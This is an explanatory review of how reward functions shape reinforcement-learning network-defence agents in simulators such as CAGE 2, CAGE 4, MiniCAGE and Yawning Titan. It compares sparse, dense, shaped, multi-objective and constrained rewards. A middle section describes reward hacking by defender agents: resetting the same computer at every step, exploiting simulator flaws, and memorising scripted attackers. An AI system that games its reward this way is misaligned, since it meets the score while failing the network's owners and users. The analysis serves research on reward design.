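The better sparse rewards include positive numbers and the dense ones are all negative, so Bates and colleagues tested whether the sign mattered. In a 10-node network, they replaced the sparse positive reward with 0 for a clean network and -1 otherwise. With decoys, this version matched the original exactly in both fixed move orders. They also made the dense reward positive, giving 1 point for each clean node. When red moved first, these agents scored 1.64, close to the negative version's 1.82 and much worse than the sparse agents' 0.90. The sign was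 therefore not the main cause of the dense agents' worse results.

A further test suggests a cause largely unrelated to which behaviour the reward encourages. Adding the same constant to every reward shouldn't change the best policy in episodes of fixed length, because it changes every policy's total by the same amount. But in their first trials, Bates and colleagues found that such constants greatly affected how well PPO learned.

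Bates and colleagues traced this to a limit on the size of each update to the neural network, which is separate from the clip range on action probabilities. In the version of PPO they used, this limit is shared by the actor, which chooses actions, and the critic, which predicts values. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless run of -1 rewards adds up to -100. A new critic predicts values near 0, so its errors are large, and correcting them uses up most of the shared limit. The actor then learns very little. When they gave the actor and the critic separate networks and separate limits, and adjusted some other settings, nearly all the shifted rewards led to the best policy in the simpler experiments.

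By the same calculation, a 50-node network entirely under red's control has a value of about -5,000 under the dense negative reward. The shared limit could therefore impair training much more with dense rewards, especially on large networks, where they did worst. Bates and colleagues didn't test the dense rewards with the modified PPO. The Yawning Titan results therefore show that dense rewards trained worse agents with standard settings, but we can't yet tell whether the cause was the content of the rewards or their size.

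### The default reward in MiniCAGE

MiniCAGE is better suited to studying the effect of weighted penalties, because its default reward has many of them. Bates and colleagues trained PPO agents in MiniCAGE for 2.5 million steps against the red agent B-line. In this version, the sparse positive reward gives 1 point when no host is compromised and the red agent is confined to the user subnet. The sparse negative reward is -1 when the red agent stops the operational server, and the sparse positive-negative reward combines the two.

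| Average result | Default reward | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Sparse negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth score per step | 1.41 | 1.29 | 1.35 | 2.77 |
| Ground truth score, worst 5 percent | 2.02 | 3.11 | 2.93 | 3.64 |
| Times red gained root access per episode: office computers | 4.20 | 20.64 | 22.16 | 1.07 |
| Enterprise hosts | 21.80 | 1.31 | 2.72 | 2.25 |
| Operational server | 8.12 | 0.33 | 3.94 | 11.55 |
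| Impacts per episode | 0.03 | 0.28 | 2.56 | 4.93 |
| Restores per episode: office computers | 16.31 | 62.93 | 62.86 | 6.67 |
| Enterprise hosts | 57.36 | 3.01 | 5.18 | 4.76 |
| All hosts | 85.58 | 66.33 | 75.18 | 28.60 |
| Default reward per 100 steps | -99 | -137 | -101 | -225 |

The default-reward agents mostly restored the hosts that the penalty weights favour. Two thirds of their restores were on enterprise hosts, where a restore avoids enough penalty in one step to offset its own, and fewer than a fifth were on office computers. The sparse positive agents, which had no such penalties, used 95 percent of their restores on office computers. Red gained root access on enterprise hosts 21.80 times per episode against the default-reward agents and 1.31 times against the sparse positive ones.

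These counts may exaggerate the difference, because they don't show how long red kept its access. The default-reward agents lost 99 points per episode, about 86 of them as penalties for their own restores, which leaves about 13 for everything red did. Red gained root access on servers about 30 times per episode, and each break-in would have lost the agents at least 1 point if it had lasted to the end of the step. At least 17 of the break-ins must therefore have ended before then. The ground truth score is designed to count such short break-ins, and the two kinds of agent had similar scores on it.

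The discrepancy is reversed for the sparse positive agents. Their restores, the listed break-ins and the Impacts would account for about 73 of their 137 points if each break-in and Impact lasted one step. Much of the rest probably comes from long periods in which red held a server or kept the operational server stopped.

#### Were the sparse agents better?

In a conference summary of their work, Bates and colleagues describe the agents trained on the simplest sparse rewards as "more effective, lower risk, and far more reproducibly trained". They add that the advantage grows with the size and realism of the environment. The Yawning Titan results mostly support the quoted description, but the MiniCAGE results support much less of it.

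The sparse positive agents' advantage was much smaller in MiniCAGE, the more realistic of the two simulators. Their ground truth score there was about 9 percent lower than the default-reward agents' score, while in Yawning Titan it was 57 percent lower than the dense agents' score. The 95 percent confidence intervals in MiniCAGE overlap slightly, at 1.24 to 1.34 for the sparse positive agents and 1.31 to 1.51 for the default-reward agents.

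The sparse positive agents carried more risk than the default-reward agents. In the worst 5 percent of results, red held an average of 3.11 hosts against the sparse positive agents and 2.02 against the default-reward agents. Red also carried out an Impact about once every four episodes against the sparse positive agents, compared with once every 33 against the default-reward agents. The sparse positive agents' results also varied more between training runs, at 0.46 on the paper's measure compared with 0.31.

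The sparse positive reward also weights outcomes implicitly, which may explain the bad tail. A clean network earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, so losing one office computer lowers the reward as much as losing every server in the factory. Once red has a foothold on one more machine, the reward gives the agent an incentive to get back to a clean network but no particular incentive to protect the operational server in the meantime. An agent that usually keeps red out can therefore do well on this reward and still fail badly when red gets through. The scores under the default reward are consistent with this explanation, since the sparse positive agents had a better median than the default-reward agents (-0.97 per step compared with -1.09) but a worse mean (-1.37 compared with -0.99).

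Bates and colleagues suggest that the sparse agents may not have explored enough and that tuning could fix the problem. They also consider that the best way to protect the operational server may be to sacrifice the enterprise hosts and keep the red agent stuck near its target, a strategy they call untenable for a real network. It might be acceptable to a factory that would lose a day's production in a shutdown.

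Despite the added penalty for Impacts, the sparse positive-negative agents allowed 2.56 per episode, nine times as many as the sparse positive agents. The agents whose only penalty was for Impacts allowed 4.93. An Impact comes at the end of a long chain of moves, so penalizing it gives the agent little information about which earlier decision let red through.

#### How good were the default-reward agents?

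The comparison also depends on how well the default-reward agents had learned, and agents in other studies have scored far better with the same reward. McFadden and colleagues, whose team included all three researchers from the reward study, trained PPO in MiniCAGE against B-line. With the same fixed order of moves in training and testing, their agents averaged between -15.8 and -19.0 per episode, compared with -99 in the reward study. Kiely and colleagues report that a plain PPO agent in the original CAGE 2 competition averaged about -17 against the same attacker.

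Each restore loses the agent 1 point, so an agent that averages -19 can't restore more than 19 times per episode on average. The default-reward agents in the sparse-reward study restored 86 times. The default reward therefore heavily penalises constant restoring rather than forcing it, and better-trained agents avoid it.

Several differences between the two studies could explain the gap. McFadden and colleagues' agents also saw which hosts red had scanned earlier and how many decoys remained, and they chose from 53 actions rather than the 145 that Bates and colleagues describe. Training settings can also matter. McFadden and colleagues ran one experiment with 20 agents for each set of settings, and changing a single setting drastically altered the final scores after the same 2.5 million steps. Bates and colleagues used default settings for their MiniCAGE PPO agents and did not search for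 better ones.

Agents trained on the sparse positive-negative reward scored -101 under the default reward, almost the same as the -99 scored by agents trained on the default reward. That is surprisingly good for agents that never received the default reward, but it also suggests that the default-reward agents had learned little about maximising it. A fairer test would train agents on the sparse rewards in McFadden and colleagues' version of the task and compare them with agents that lose 17 points.

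### When restoring costs nothing

Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards can lead agents to use costly actions sparingly even without a penalty for them. In MiniCAGE, the sparse positive agents restored less often than the default-reward agents, 66 times per episode compared with 86. But 66 restores in 100 steps is still frequent, and 63 of them interrupted people's office computers.

In Yawning Titan, the sparse agents used more restores than the dense ones when red moved first.

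| Reward function | Restores per 100 steps | Decoys per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 100 | 0 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 100 | 0 |
| Dense negative | 88.4 | 11.6 |
| Complex dense negative | 81.3 | 18.7 |

Red did nothing in about ten of those 100 steps, so about ten restores had nothing to repair. The sparse agents could have scanned the network instead without losing any reward, but they had no reason to avoid an unneeded restore. When blue moved first, the sparse positive agents likewise placed a decoy in 99 of every 100 steps.

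Restoring at every step gets a perfect result under both the sparse reward and the ground truth score when red moves first, because neither measure counts the disruption to the person using the computer. In an office, this policy would mean resetting the same computer all day, even when nobody was attacking it.

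## How do agents exploit what the reward or simulator leaves out?

The Yawning Titan agents that restored the same computer at every step earned a perfect reward because the reward didn't count the interruptions. Hicks and colleagues call it reward hacking when an agent maximises its reward without producing a valid defence. A network defender can do this by ignoring a harm that the reward omits, or by repeating an action that a flaw in the simulator makes too effective. It can also learn the habits of a scripted attacker. The agent does stop the attack in that case, so it isn't cheating, but what it has learned may be useless against other attackers.

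First-hand reports of reward hacking by network-defence agents are rare. The most vivid example, an agent that locks every account, is hypothetical. Reward hacking may be more common than the reports suggest, because researchers usually publish average rewards, and an agent that games its reward has a good average.

### Costs that the reward omits

McFadden and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a policy that locks all the accounts on a network because its rewards are misaligned. This stops attackers from logging in, but it also locks out legitimate users.

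An agent couldn't learn that policy in CAGE 2, which has no action for locking accounts or disconnecting machines, but the reward wouldn't discourage it. In Kiely and colleagues' formula, Restore is the only defensive action with a penalty, and no term counts the users. If the agent could disconnect every machine without a penalty, it could score close to 0, the best possible total.

Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025) had to allow for this in *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, when they added three more of the actions that human defenders have to CAGE 2. Isolate disconnects a host, Unisolate reconnects it, and Patch makes it harder to exploit. Red can't attack an isolated host or use it to attack others. But red keeps any access it already has and can continue once blue reconnects the host, unless blue has cleaned it with Remove or Restore.

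To represent the disruption, Tholl and colleagues deduct 0.2 points for isolating an office computer, 0.4 for an enterprise host and 0.5 for an operational one. But blue loses 1 point for each step that red controls the operational server, and 10 more for each Impact. An agent would therefore score better by disconnecting the server than by risking its loss, even if the 0.5-point penalty recurs at every step, which is unclear from the published description. Disconnecting the server could harm the factory as much as letting red stop it.

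Isolation might also defeat one of the original designers' safeguards. According to Foley and colleagues, red has a foothold that blue can't remove "to prevent trivial defence strategies". If isolation works on the foothold machine, blue can trap red there in one step. Disconnecting an infected computer is often the right response on a real network, but in CAGE 2 it would end the contest. This possibility follows from the published rules, and Tholl and colleagues don't report an agent using it. They also don't report how often their agents isolated hosts, so it is hard to judge whether the penalties were high enough.

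A designer can set a limit on disruption instead of penalising each disruption. In *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023), the defender's reward is the attacker's latest reward with the sign reversed, which by itself would favour taking the whole network offline. The rules therefore include an availability constraint, and a defender that breaks it loses the game and receives a large penalty.

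A reward can also omit parts of the network. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) uses a version of the CAGE 2 network with extra servers that stand for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The standard reward doesn't cover these servers, so an agent trained on it alone has no direct incentive to protect them.

#### Free actions in CAGE 2

In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole and colleagues (2025) examined what two trained agents from the CAGE 2 competition did during their episodes and found that certain important actions were 40 to 99 percent ineffective.

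The reward doesn't penalise the Remove action, so an agent loses nothing by using it on clean hosts when no other action would be more useful. On a real computer, stopping processes on a vague suspicion could interrupt someone's work.

A useless Remove doesn't earn the agent any reward, so it would be a symptom of a missing penalty rather than a full case of reward hacking. A useless Restore loses a point, so an agent that wastes Restores scores badly on its own reward. Strange behaviour can mean that an agent hasn't learned well.

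### A reward that counts the users

CAGE 4 puts a simulated user on every host. The user randomly either works on its own machine or tries to reach a service elsewhere. According to TTCP's instructions, blue loses points when the local work fails, when the user can't reach a service or reaches one that red has compromised, and when red carries out an Impact. The penalties depend on the zone and on which military mission is under way. The table shows some of them.

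| Zone and phase | Local work fails | Access to a service fails | Red impact or access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters, all phases | -1 | -1 | -3 |
| Operational zone A, before the missions | -1 | -1 | -1 |
| Operational zone A, during its own mission | -10 | 0 | -10 |
| Contractor network, before the missions | 0 | -5 | -5 |
| Contractor network, during either mission | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CAGE 4 corrects a serious omission in CAGE 2, where blue loses 1 point for a Restore no matter who is using the machine. In CAGE 4, a Restore takes five steps, during which the user can't work. If the user of a host in operational zone A tries to work locally at each step, blue loses 5 points before the missions or 50 during the zone's own mission, plus the fixed penalty of 1 point. Blue also loses points whenever blocking traffic between zones stops a user from making a permitted connection, so an agent that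 shut everyone out would score badly.

The zeros in the table leave some possible loopholes, though these are not observed exploits. During the missions, nothing that happens in the contractor network affects the reward, even though the drones are controlled through it. During its own mission, operational zone A has no penalty for failed access to services, even though users may still connect to services inside the zone.

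The reward still involves a trade-off between disrupting users and stopping attackers. In operational zone A during its mission, the blue agent loses as many points for one failed piece of user work as for one Impact. On those penalties alone, it would score higher by allowing one Impact than by making the user's work fail twice.

The total score also doesn't show how much the users suffered. Rice and colleagues found that the simulator's function for breaking the reward into its parts stops with an error. The official evaluation records a total for each episode but not the reward for each step. Two teams could have the same score even if one let red do more damage and the other interrupted more users.

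Even when the reward takes users into account, agents may not learn to keep services available to them. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) trained several kinds of agent in CAGE 4. To explain weak results, the paper suggests that its shaped rewards, which add intermediate points to guide learning, probably didn't capture enough of this aim. It didn't test that explanation.

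The same paper's TERLA agents took no action more than 90 percent of the time. A single-agent version scored -2,048, a loss about 69 percent smaller than that of a team that never acts. Inactivity may be a sensible way to avoid interrupting users, or it may mean that the agent has learned only a few useful responses. The score alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Flaws and actions that work too well

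Patch, the other main addition by Tholl and colleagues, shows how easily a realistic action can become a loophole. Each host has a patch score between 0 and 1, which is the probability that red will fail when it tries to exploit the host or escalate its rights there. The score starts at 0, and each use of Patch adds 0.3. If nothing lowered the score, four patches would make a host immune for the rest of the episode, and blue could fully protect the operational server before red could reach it.

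Tholl and colleagues therefore made each of red's attacks lower the score by 0.35, partly to "prevent blue from continually exploiting it". One attack now undoes slightly more than one patch. Suppose blue has raised a host's score to 1 and patches it again after every attack. The first attack is certain to fail, but it lowers the score to 0.65, and the next patch raises it only to 0.95. The second attack then has a 5 percent chance of success, and the chance rises by 5 percentage points with each further attack. Red is more likely than not to get in within six attacks.

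The limit was a precaution, and the paper doesn't describe an agent that abused an earlier version. Tholl and colleagues present the falling score as a way of simulating reconnaissance, but it makes the action less realistic, because a real patch doesn't wear off when someone attacks the machine.

They then trained PPO agents in the original and changed simulators, with ten runs in each, and judged the policies to be about equally good. The changed simulator uses a different reward scale and has no decoys, so the raw scores aren't comparable. The result shows that agents can still learn with the new actions, but it is much weaker evidence that the new rules are free of loopholes.

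The agents may have been too weak to find any exploits. In preliminary tests of 150 episodes per run, the best PPO settings scored -48.5 and the best DQN settings -107.7. The baseline PPO agent in the CAGE 2 competition lost fewer than 9 points in 30 steps against either attacker, though that agent could use decoys. Tholl and colleagues acknowledge that their runs may have ended before the agents had finished learning.

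#### Bugs in the competition simulators

CAGE 2 also had bugs that an agent could have used. Only some of red's exploits reliably triggered the penalty, so an agent could have learned to guard against those and neglect the rest. Emerson and colleagues also found that one type of decoy stayed on a host permanently, and that some exploits failed on hosts where they should have worked. They think the bugs probably influenced the agents' strategies, but they don't show an agent taking advantage of one.

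In CAGE 4, the penalty for an action can depend on how a researcher connects the agents to the simulator. The simulator deducts points for each Restore action it receives from outside, but not for Restores by agents it runs itself. Rice and colleagues suspect that this affected the published results for HC-MARL. In the trials that counted actions, its agents restored between 227 and 233 hosts per episode, which should lose at least 227 points, yet the same version's published score is -146.2. Rice and colleagues haven't established whether the scored runs used far fewer Restores or the penalty was missing.

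A flaw can also hurt an agent that doesn't learn to avoid it. After 400 rounds, the four copies of KEEP that Rice and colleagues trained without the check for busy agents still hadn't learned to wait. They sent an average of 152 Restores per episode to busy agents, and each one lost a point and did nothing. This is a reason not to assume that an agent will discover every quirk in a simulator during training. TTCP reserves the right to remove entries that gain an unfair advantage by exploiting "any mechanism", but the organisers can do so only if they notice the exploit.

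### Attackers that follow a script

In the clearest observed cases, agents benefit from the simplicity of the simulator's attackers. Foley and colleagues designed their defender around the different opening moves of two attackers, B-line and Meander. At the fourth step, a controller decides which attacker is present and selects an agent specialised against it to defend the network. They built one controller from a hand-written rule and trained another for 15,000 steps, with a reward of 1 for a correct guess and -1 for a wrong one.

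The B-line specialist was especially likely to overfit, that is, to learn the details of one route instead of a general defence. Foley and colleagues countered this with a curiosity bonus, an extra reward for exploring situations whose outcome the agent can't yet predict. In training, their two specialists reached peak average scores of -11.5 and -12.2 against B-line, compared with -13.5 for the earlier design they built on. The bonus led the agents to try more things, but they still faced only the scripted version of B-line.

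CAGE 2's attackers also choose exploits predictably. Emerson and colleagues tabulate the exploits' priorities, which run from 7 for an attack on a file-transfer service down to 0.1 for guessing login passwords. The operational server's only real weakness is its login service, which has a priority of 0.1. All four decoys that suit this server have higher priorities, so any of them should draw red away from the real service. According to the same tables, every host that blue has to protect except User1 can run a decoy that ranks above all its real services.

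An agent can learn which decoys work against one scripted attacker without knowing anything about attackers in general. Claypoole and colleagues found that decoys blocked up to 94 percent of the exploits that would have immediately given the scripted attacker root access. A human intruder who noticed a fake service would probably try something else, so this figure measures how well decoys work against the script.

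CAGE 4's standard attacker is harder to anticipate because it chooses its actions at random, but the probabilities are fixed. When it has root access on a host and hasn't yet searched that host's subnet, it has a 50% chance of looking for more machines, a 25% chance of using Impact and a 25% chance of degrading services. TTCP's instructions say that red agents use randomly selected strategies, but the official evaluation runs this one attacker in all 100 episodes. A defender can't memorise the attacker's route, but can still learn to rely on the time the attacker spends searching instead of doing damage.

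## Which other ways of setting the reward have been tried?

Hand-picked penalties can distort what an agent learns, so researchers have tried other ways to guide it. Some add extra rewards that cancel out over an episode, some rescale the penalties, and some use a language model to choose the reward values. Others score security and service separately or set a limit on disruption. Only some of these methods have been tested in network defence, and only in small experiments.

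### Hints that cancel out

A sparse reward seldom tells an agent whether it is getting closer to its goal. Potential-based shaping adds more frequent hints. The designer chooses a potential function Φ(s), which rates how good a state s is, and at each step the agent receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s') - Φ(s)

where s' is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potential function the designer chooses.

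Suppose the potential Φ is minus the number of hosts red controls, γ is 0.9 and an episode lasts three steps. Red controls two hosts at the start, and Φ is 0 once the episode ends.

| Defence | Hosts red holds before each step | Extra reward at each step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2, 3, 2 | -0.7, 1.2, 2.0 | -0.7 + 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.81 × 2.0 = 2.0 |
| Strong | 2, 1, 0 | 1.1, 1.0, 0.0 | 1.1 + 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.81 × 0.0 = 2.0 |

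Both defenders collect the same total, because the terms in the middle cancel:

[γΦ(s₁) - Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) - Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) - Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) - Φ(s₀)

With Φ(s₃) at 0, only -Φ(s₀) remains, which is 2 here. Blue can't change the starting state, so shaping adds the same amount to every policy's total reward and doesn't change their ranking. But the strong defender gets its extra reward sooner, which can speed up learning.

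*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains why the final potential has to be 0. If red still held two hosts at the end of the weak defence and the designer left the potential at -2, the total would be 0.54 instead of 2, and the agent would have a new reason to clean hosts just before the episode ended.

Other kinds of bonus can lead an agent to keep repeating whatever earns the bonus. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a football player who earns points for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. A defender that earned a point for each host it cleaned could gain by letting red back in and cleaning the same host again. If the bonus came from a potential function, the defender would lose as much when red got in as it gained from the cleaning, apart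 from the effect of discounting.

CAGE 2's penalty for Restore doesn't cancel in this way. An agent that restores 20 hosts loses 20 points before discounting, whatever states it passes through, so the penalty can change which policy is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any addition without the potential-based form may do this, unless the designer knows more about the task. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is safe too.)

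A designer may want a penalty to change the best policy, since an owner who cares about interruptions needs a different defender from one who doesn't. But the penalty is then part of the goal, and the proof doesn't help in choosing its size. Potential-based shaping also preserves any fault in the original reward. If that reward makes it optimal to reset the same computer at every step, the policy remains optimal after shaping.

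Converting an existing bonus into a potential is difficult. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a general conversion method that was later found to be able to change the best policy. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), the method protects only the first action in an episode. One remedy is to shrink the bonus to zero during training. This work comes from general reinforcement learning, not network defence.

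#### When the agent can't see the state

A simulator tracks which hosts red controls, so a training program can calculate Φ from the true state even though blue can't see it. The terms still cancel, but blue may then lose a point when red takes over a host without raising an alert, and rewards that change for reasons blue can't see are harder to learn from.

The potential can instead depend on the defender's belief. *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (2022), a study of tracking a smell to its source, shows that a belief-based potential also preserves the best policy. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) averages the potential over the states the agent considers possible. If the defender thinks there is a 27 percent chance that the attacker controls a host, that host contributes -0.27 to the potential.

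If blue's beliefs are accurate, the expected gains and losses from inspecting the host balance out. Ignoring discounting, blue has a 27 percent chance of losing 0.73 points and a 73 percent chance of gaining 0.27. If the potential instead counted only the intrusions blue had found, every discovery would bring an immediate loss. That loss would be cancelled by the end of the episode, but an agent early in training might learn to stop looking for intrusions.

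Keeping accurate beliefs about a whole network requires a model of the attack and a lot of computation. Bates and colleagues consider it an open question whether a designer can build a suitable potential function for network defence, given how much the defender can't see.

### Rescaled penalties and curiosity

*Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* tested adjustments to CAGE 2's penalties in 2023. Its three researchers, who later compared sparse and dense rewards, retrained Cardiff's winning PPO agent in a repaired version of the simulator and then changed its reward in six ways. They trained 15 agents for each version and attacker, for 75,000 episodes each. The table gives average scores over 100 steps, all calculated with the original CAGE 2 reward.

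| Reward during training | B-line | Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Original penalties | -15.99 | -17.00 |
| All penalties divided by 10 | -15.95 | -43.70 |
| All penalties multiplied by 10 | -16.13 | -17.24 |
| Only the larger penalties (1 and 10) multiplied by 10 | -15.68 | -42.21 |
| 0.1 points for each step without a penalty | -15.46 | -17.01 |
| 1 point for each step without a penalty | -15.85 | -17.21 |
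| Original penalties plus a curiosity bonus | -18.13 | -18.97 |

Dividing every penalty by 10 doesn't change which policy is best, so the poor result against Meander must come from the training. Agents trained with these smaller penalties also learned more slowly against B-line, though they caught up. The two versions with larger penalties learned faster than the original during the first 10,000 episodes against B-line but finished with about the same score.

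Multiplying only the larger penalties changes the trade-offs, because a server then counts 100 times as much as an office computer instead of 10 times. If the change also applied to the 1-point penalty for Restore, an agent would need 100 steps, the length of the episode, to recover the points it lost by restoring an office computer. Against Meander, these agents lost about 0.52 points per step in the second half of the episode. Leaving all four office computers to the attacker would account for 0.4 of that, but the paper doesn't break the scores down.

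The positive rewards made little difference. The researchers note that these agents didn't try to game the reward by avoiding scans of suspicious machines. That is unsurprising, because CAGE 2 calculates the reward from the true state, so an agent gains nothing by failing to notice an intruder.

The curiosity bonus, which rewards exploration, lowered the average score against both attackers and made the results more variable. But Foley and colleagues had found such a bonus useful against B-line in earlier versions of the simulator. Bates and colleagues (2023) suggest two explanations: Cardiff's agent already chose its decoys well without more exploration, and some of the earlier gains may have come from unusual strategies that exploited bugs.

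In their 2026 paper, Bates and colleagues call these results inconclusive. Most of the differences from the original reward were too small to be statistically significant, and the two large ones appeared against only one attacker. The 2023 study also judged every agent by its CAGE 2 score, used a single training algorithm and network size, and didn't examine the order of moves or the worst episodes.

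### Rewards from a language model

Mukherjee and colleagues, who trained agents to place decoys in Cyberwheel, tested whether a language model could improve on rewards that experts had written. They prompted Claude Sonnet 4 to act as an expert in cyber operations and modify the experts' reward file. This produced two rewards for the blue (defending) agent and the "stealthy" and "aggressive" reward values for the red (attacking) agent.

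The model gave each attacker persona two penalties per action. Blue loses the first when red carries out the action on a real host and the second at every later step. For a port scan by the "aggressive" attacker, blue loses 10 points and then 3 per step. For the same scan by the "stealthy" attacker, it loses 1 point and then 5 per step. After five more steps, blue has lost 25 points to the aggressive scan and 26 to the stealthy one.

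Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the blue agent may treat the stealthy attacker as less of a threat because the attacker's actions have low values. The recurring penalties and one of their results suggest the opposite. The agent with the second model reward used decoys for 34.2 percent of its actions with the stealthy values and 22.4 percent with the aggressive ones.

Points that recur at each step also change what the blue rewards encourage. The first model reward gives 20 points for a decoy and 2 more at each later step, so a decoy placed with 50 steps left earns about 120 points even if red never touches it. In the second model reward, placing a decoy and doing nothing both lose 5 points at first, but the decoy then loses 0.5 per step while doing nothing loses 1. With 50 steps left, the decoy loses 30 points in total and doing nothing loses 55, so the reward still favours placing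 decoys over waiting.

#### Was the test independent of the rewards?

Mukherjee and colleagues measured how many steps passed before red first did damage. Unlike total scores, that number doesn't depend on the points assigned to red's actions.

The test still favours some rewards over others. The expert reward trains an agent to use few decoys, but using fewer doesn't improve its test score. The score also leaves out how many hosts the attacker took over before the first damage and what happened afterwards. Each published figure depends on the worst two or three of 50 episodes, and the best reward for each set of attacker values won by only three to five steps. These results are weak evidence that the language model wrote better rewards.

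A language model could suggest a potential function instead. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) does this outside network defence, using a model that also interprets images. The extra rewards cancel even if the model's ratings are wrong or change during training, so mistakes may slow learning but can't change which policy is best.

### Scoring security and service separately

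A single reward total does not show how much service an agent gave up for security. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps a separate score for each aim, so the owner can see the possible trade-offs before choosing one. O'Driscoll, Hagen and colleagues tried this in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence* (2024), using an enlarged CAGE 2 network with nine office computers and six enterprise servers. Each episode lasted 512 steps, and the attacker was Meander.

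The security score was the usual CAGE 2 reward. The service score counted how many ports a simulated user could reach on randomly chosen machines. O'Driscoll and colleagues used a version of PPO that calculates a separate advantage for each score and combines the two using chosen weights. They trained 11 policies, changing the weights by 0.1 each time, and tested each in 1,000 episodes. The table shows three of the policies.

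| Weight on security | Weight on service | Security score | Service score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | -687 | 2,360 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | -1,159 | 4,817 |
| 0.0 | 1.0 | -4,577 | 5,498 |

The middle policy doubles the service score. O'Driscoll and colleagues describe its effect on security as minimal, but the security loss grows by about 69 percent. Whether that is a good trade depends on the network owner's priorities. The policy that most favours service is much harder to justify. It adds only 681 more points of service and loses another 3,418 points of security, because the red agent starts disrupting the operational server.

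An operator could also change priorities during an attack. In one demonstration, the researchers switched between the two extreme policies halfway through an episode, and the trends in both scores changed.

Using separate scores still leaves the problem of choosing what to measure. Blue can raise the service score without helping anyone do their work by starting extra services, which open more ports. Restoring a machine closes those ports and lowers the score. A better measure would count only the services that users need.

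Each set of weights also needs its own policy, which takes about four hours to train. O'Driscoll and colleagues therefore tried a single network that takes a target for each score as input. It took 48 hours to train and mostly produced the same results whatever targets they gave it. The network learns from episodes that scored well, and the simulator has so much randomness that the network can't distinguish good decisions from lucky ones.

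In a separate test on two parts of the security score, the multi-objective version of PPO did about 17 percent better than ordinary PPO. The two parts had equal weights, so both methods had the same best policy. The improvement must therefore have come from easier training, not from a better statement of the goal.

### Limits on disruption

Constrained reinforcement learning maximises the reward while keeping each kind of disruption within a set limit. An owner may find it easier to say "no more than 50 restores" than to decide how many points a restore is worth. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) tested this approach in CAGE 4. The team of five agents could use at most 50 restores per episode, 10 restores without a visible alert, and 20 commands to block or allow traffic.

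The agents still learn from a penalty for each kind of disruption, but the training program sets its weight λ. After each batch of episodes, it applies

new λ = max(0, λ + 0.01 × (average use - budget))

If the team averages 355 Restores against a budget of 50, the weight rises by 3.05. If the average falls to 15, the weight drops by 0.35, though it can never go below zero. A separate rule blocks an action once the team has used up its budget.

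| Team | Restores per episode | Episodes over the Restore budget | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 0% | -6,792 |
| Acts at random | 426 | 100% | -5,149 |
| Trained without limits | 355 | 100% | -3,979 |
| Trained with limits | 15.5 | 0.3% | -6,992 |

The constrained team stayed within its limits, partly because the blocking rule makes them hard to exceed. But it scored worse than a team that did nothing, which also stays within every limit. Silva presents the lower score as a trade-off for safer operation, though the trade-off isn't worthwhile if the defender protects the network less well than doing nothing.

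Fifty Restores can still be enough for a good defence, since H-MARL Expert uses about 37 per episode and scores around -130. Silva's agents trained for only 200 episodes, and even the team without limits was far behind the published CAGE 4 agents. A more useful experiment would add the limits to a team that already defends well.

O'Driscoll and colleagues also tried ranking the aims in strict order, so that the agent improves a less important aim only after securing the most important one. The method ran slowly on their network and hadn't produced policies as good as the weighted ones by the time they published.

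### Training on the worst episodes

An average score can hide a rare disaster, so some researchers also look at the average over an agent's worst episodes, such as the worst 5 percent. This measure is called conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Bates and colleagues used it to compare trained agents, and they describe training with it as a promising direction for network defence. Researchers in other areas of reinforcement learning already train agents this way.

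In an early attempt in CAGE 4, Silva trained one version of a team only on the worst tenth of the episodes in each batch, or on the single worst episode if the batch was small, such as eight episodes. The worst tenth of this team's episodes averaged -6,509, compared with -6,226 for a similar team that learned from every episode. The comparison is weak evidence because Silva trained each team only once and gave the second team twice as many episodes.

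Silva's full system combines this idea with budgets and several other changes. It scored -8,144, worse than the simpler constrained team, and went over the Restore budget in 13.8 percent of episodes. Its published formula appears to have a sign error. It subtracts a tenth of the worst episode's advantage instead of adding it, which reduces that episode's influence on that part of the training to 0.9 times its normal level.

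## What happens when the network changes?

Even with a well-chosen reward, a defensive agent usually trains on a single network. But company networks change all the time as staff replace servers, laptops join and leave, and administrators open new connections between departments. Many trained agents defend badly after such changes, and some can't run at all.

### Why a trained policy fits only one network

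A standard policy takes in a fixed-length list of numbers and has one output for each action on a fixed list. The input does not include the hosts' names. In CAGE 2, the policy learns which server a group of four bits describes only because those bits described the same server in every training episode.

Suppose place 1 in the list belongs to a Linux mail server and place 2 to a Windows file server. The agent has learned to choose action 4 when place 2 shows a scan. Action 4 starts a fake Windows service on the host in place 2. An administrator then sorts the list alphabetically, which swaps the two servers' places but changes nothing in the network itself. When red scans the mail server, the agent sees a scan in place 2 and chooses action 4, which fails because the mail server runs Linux.

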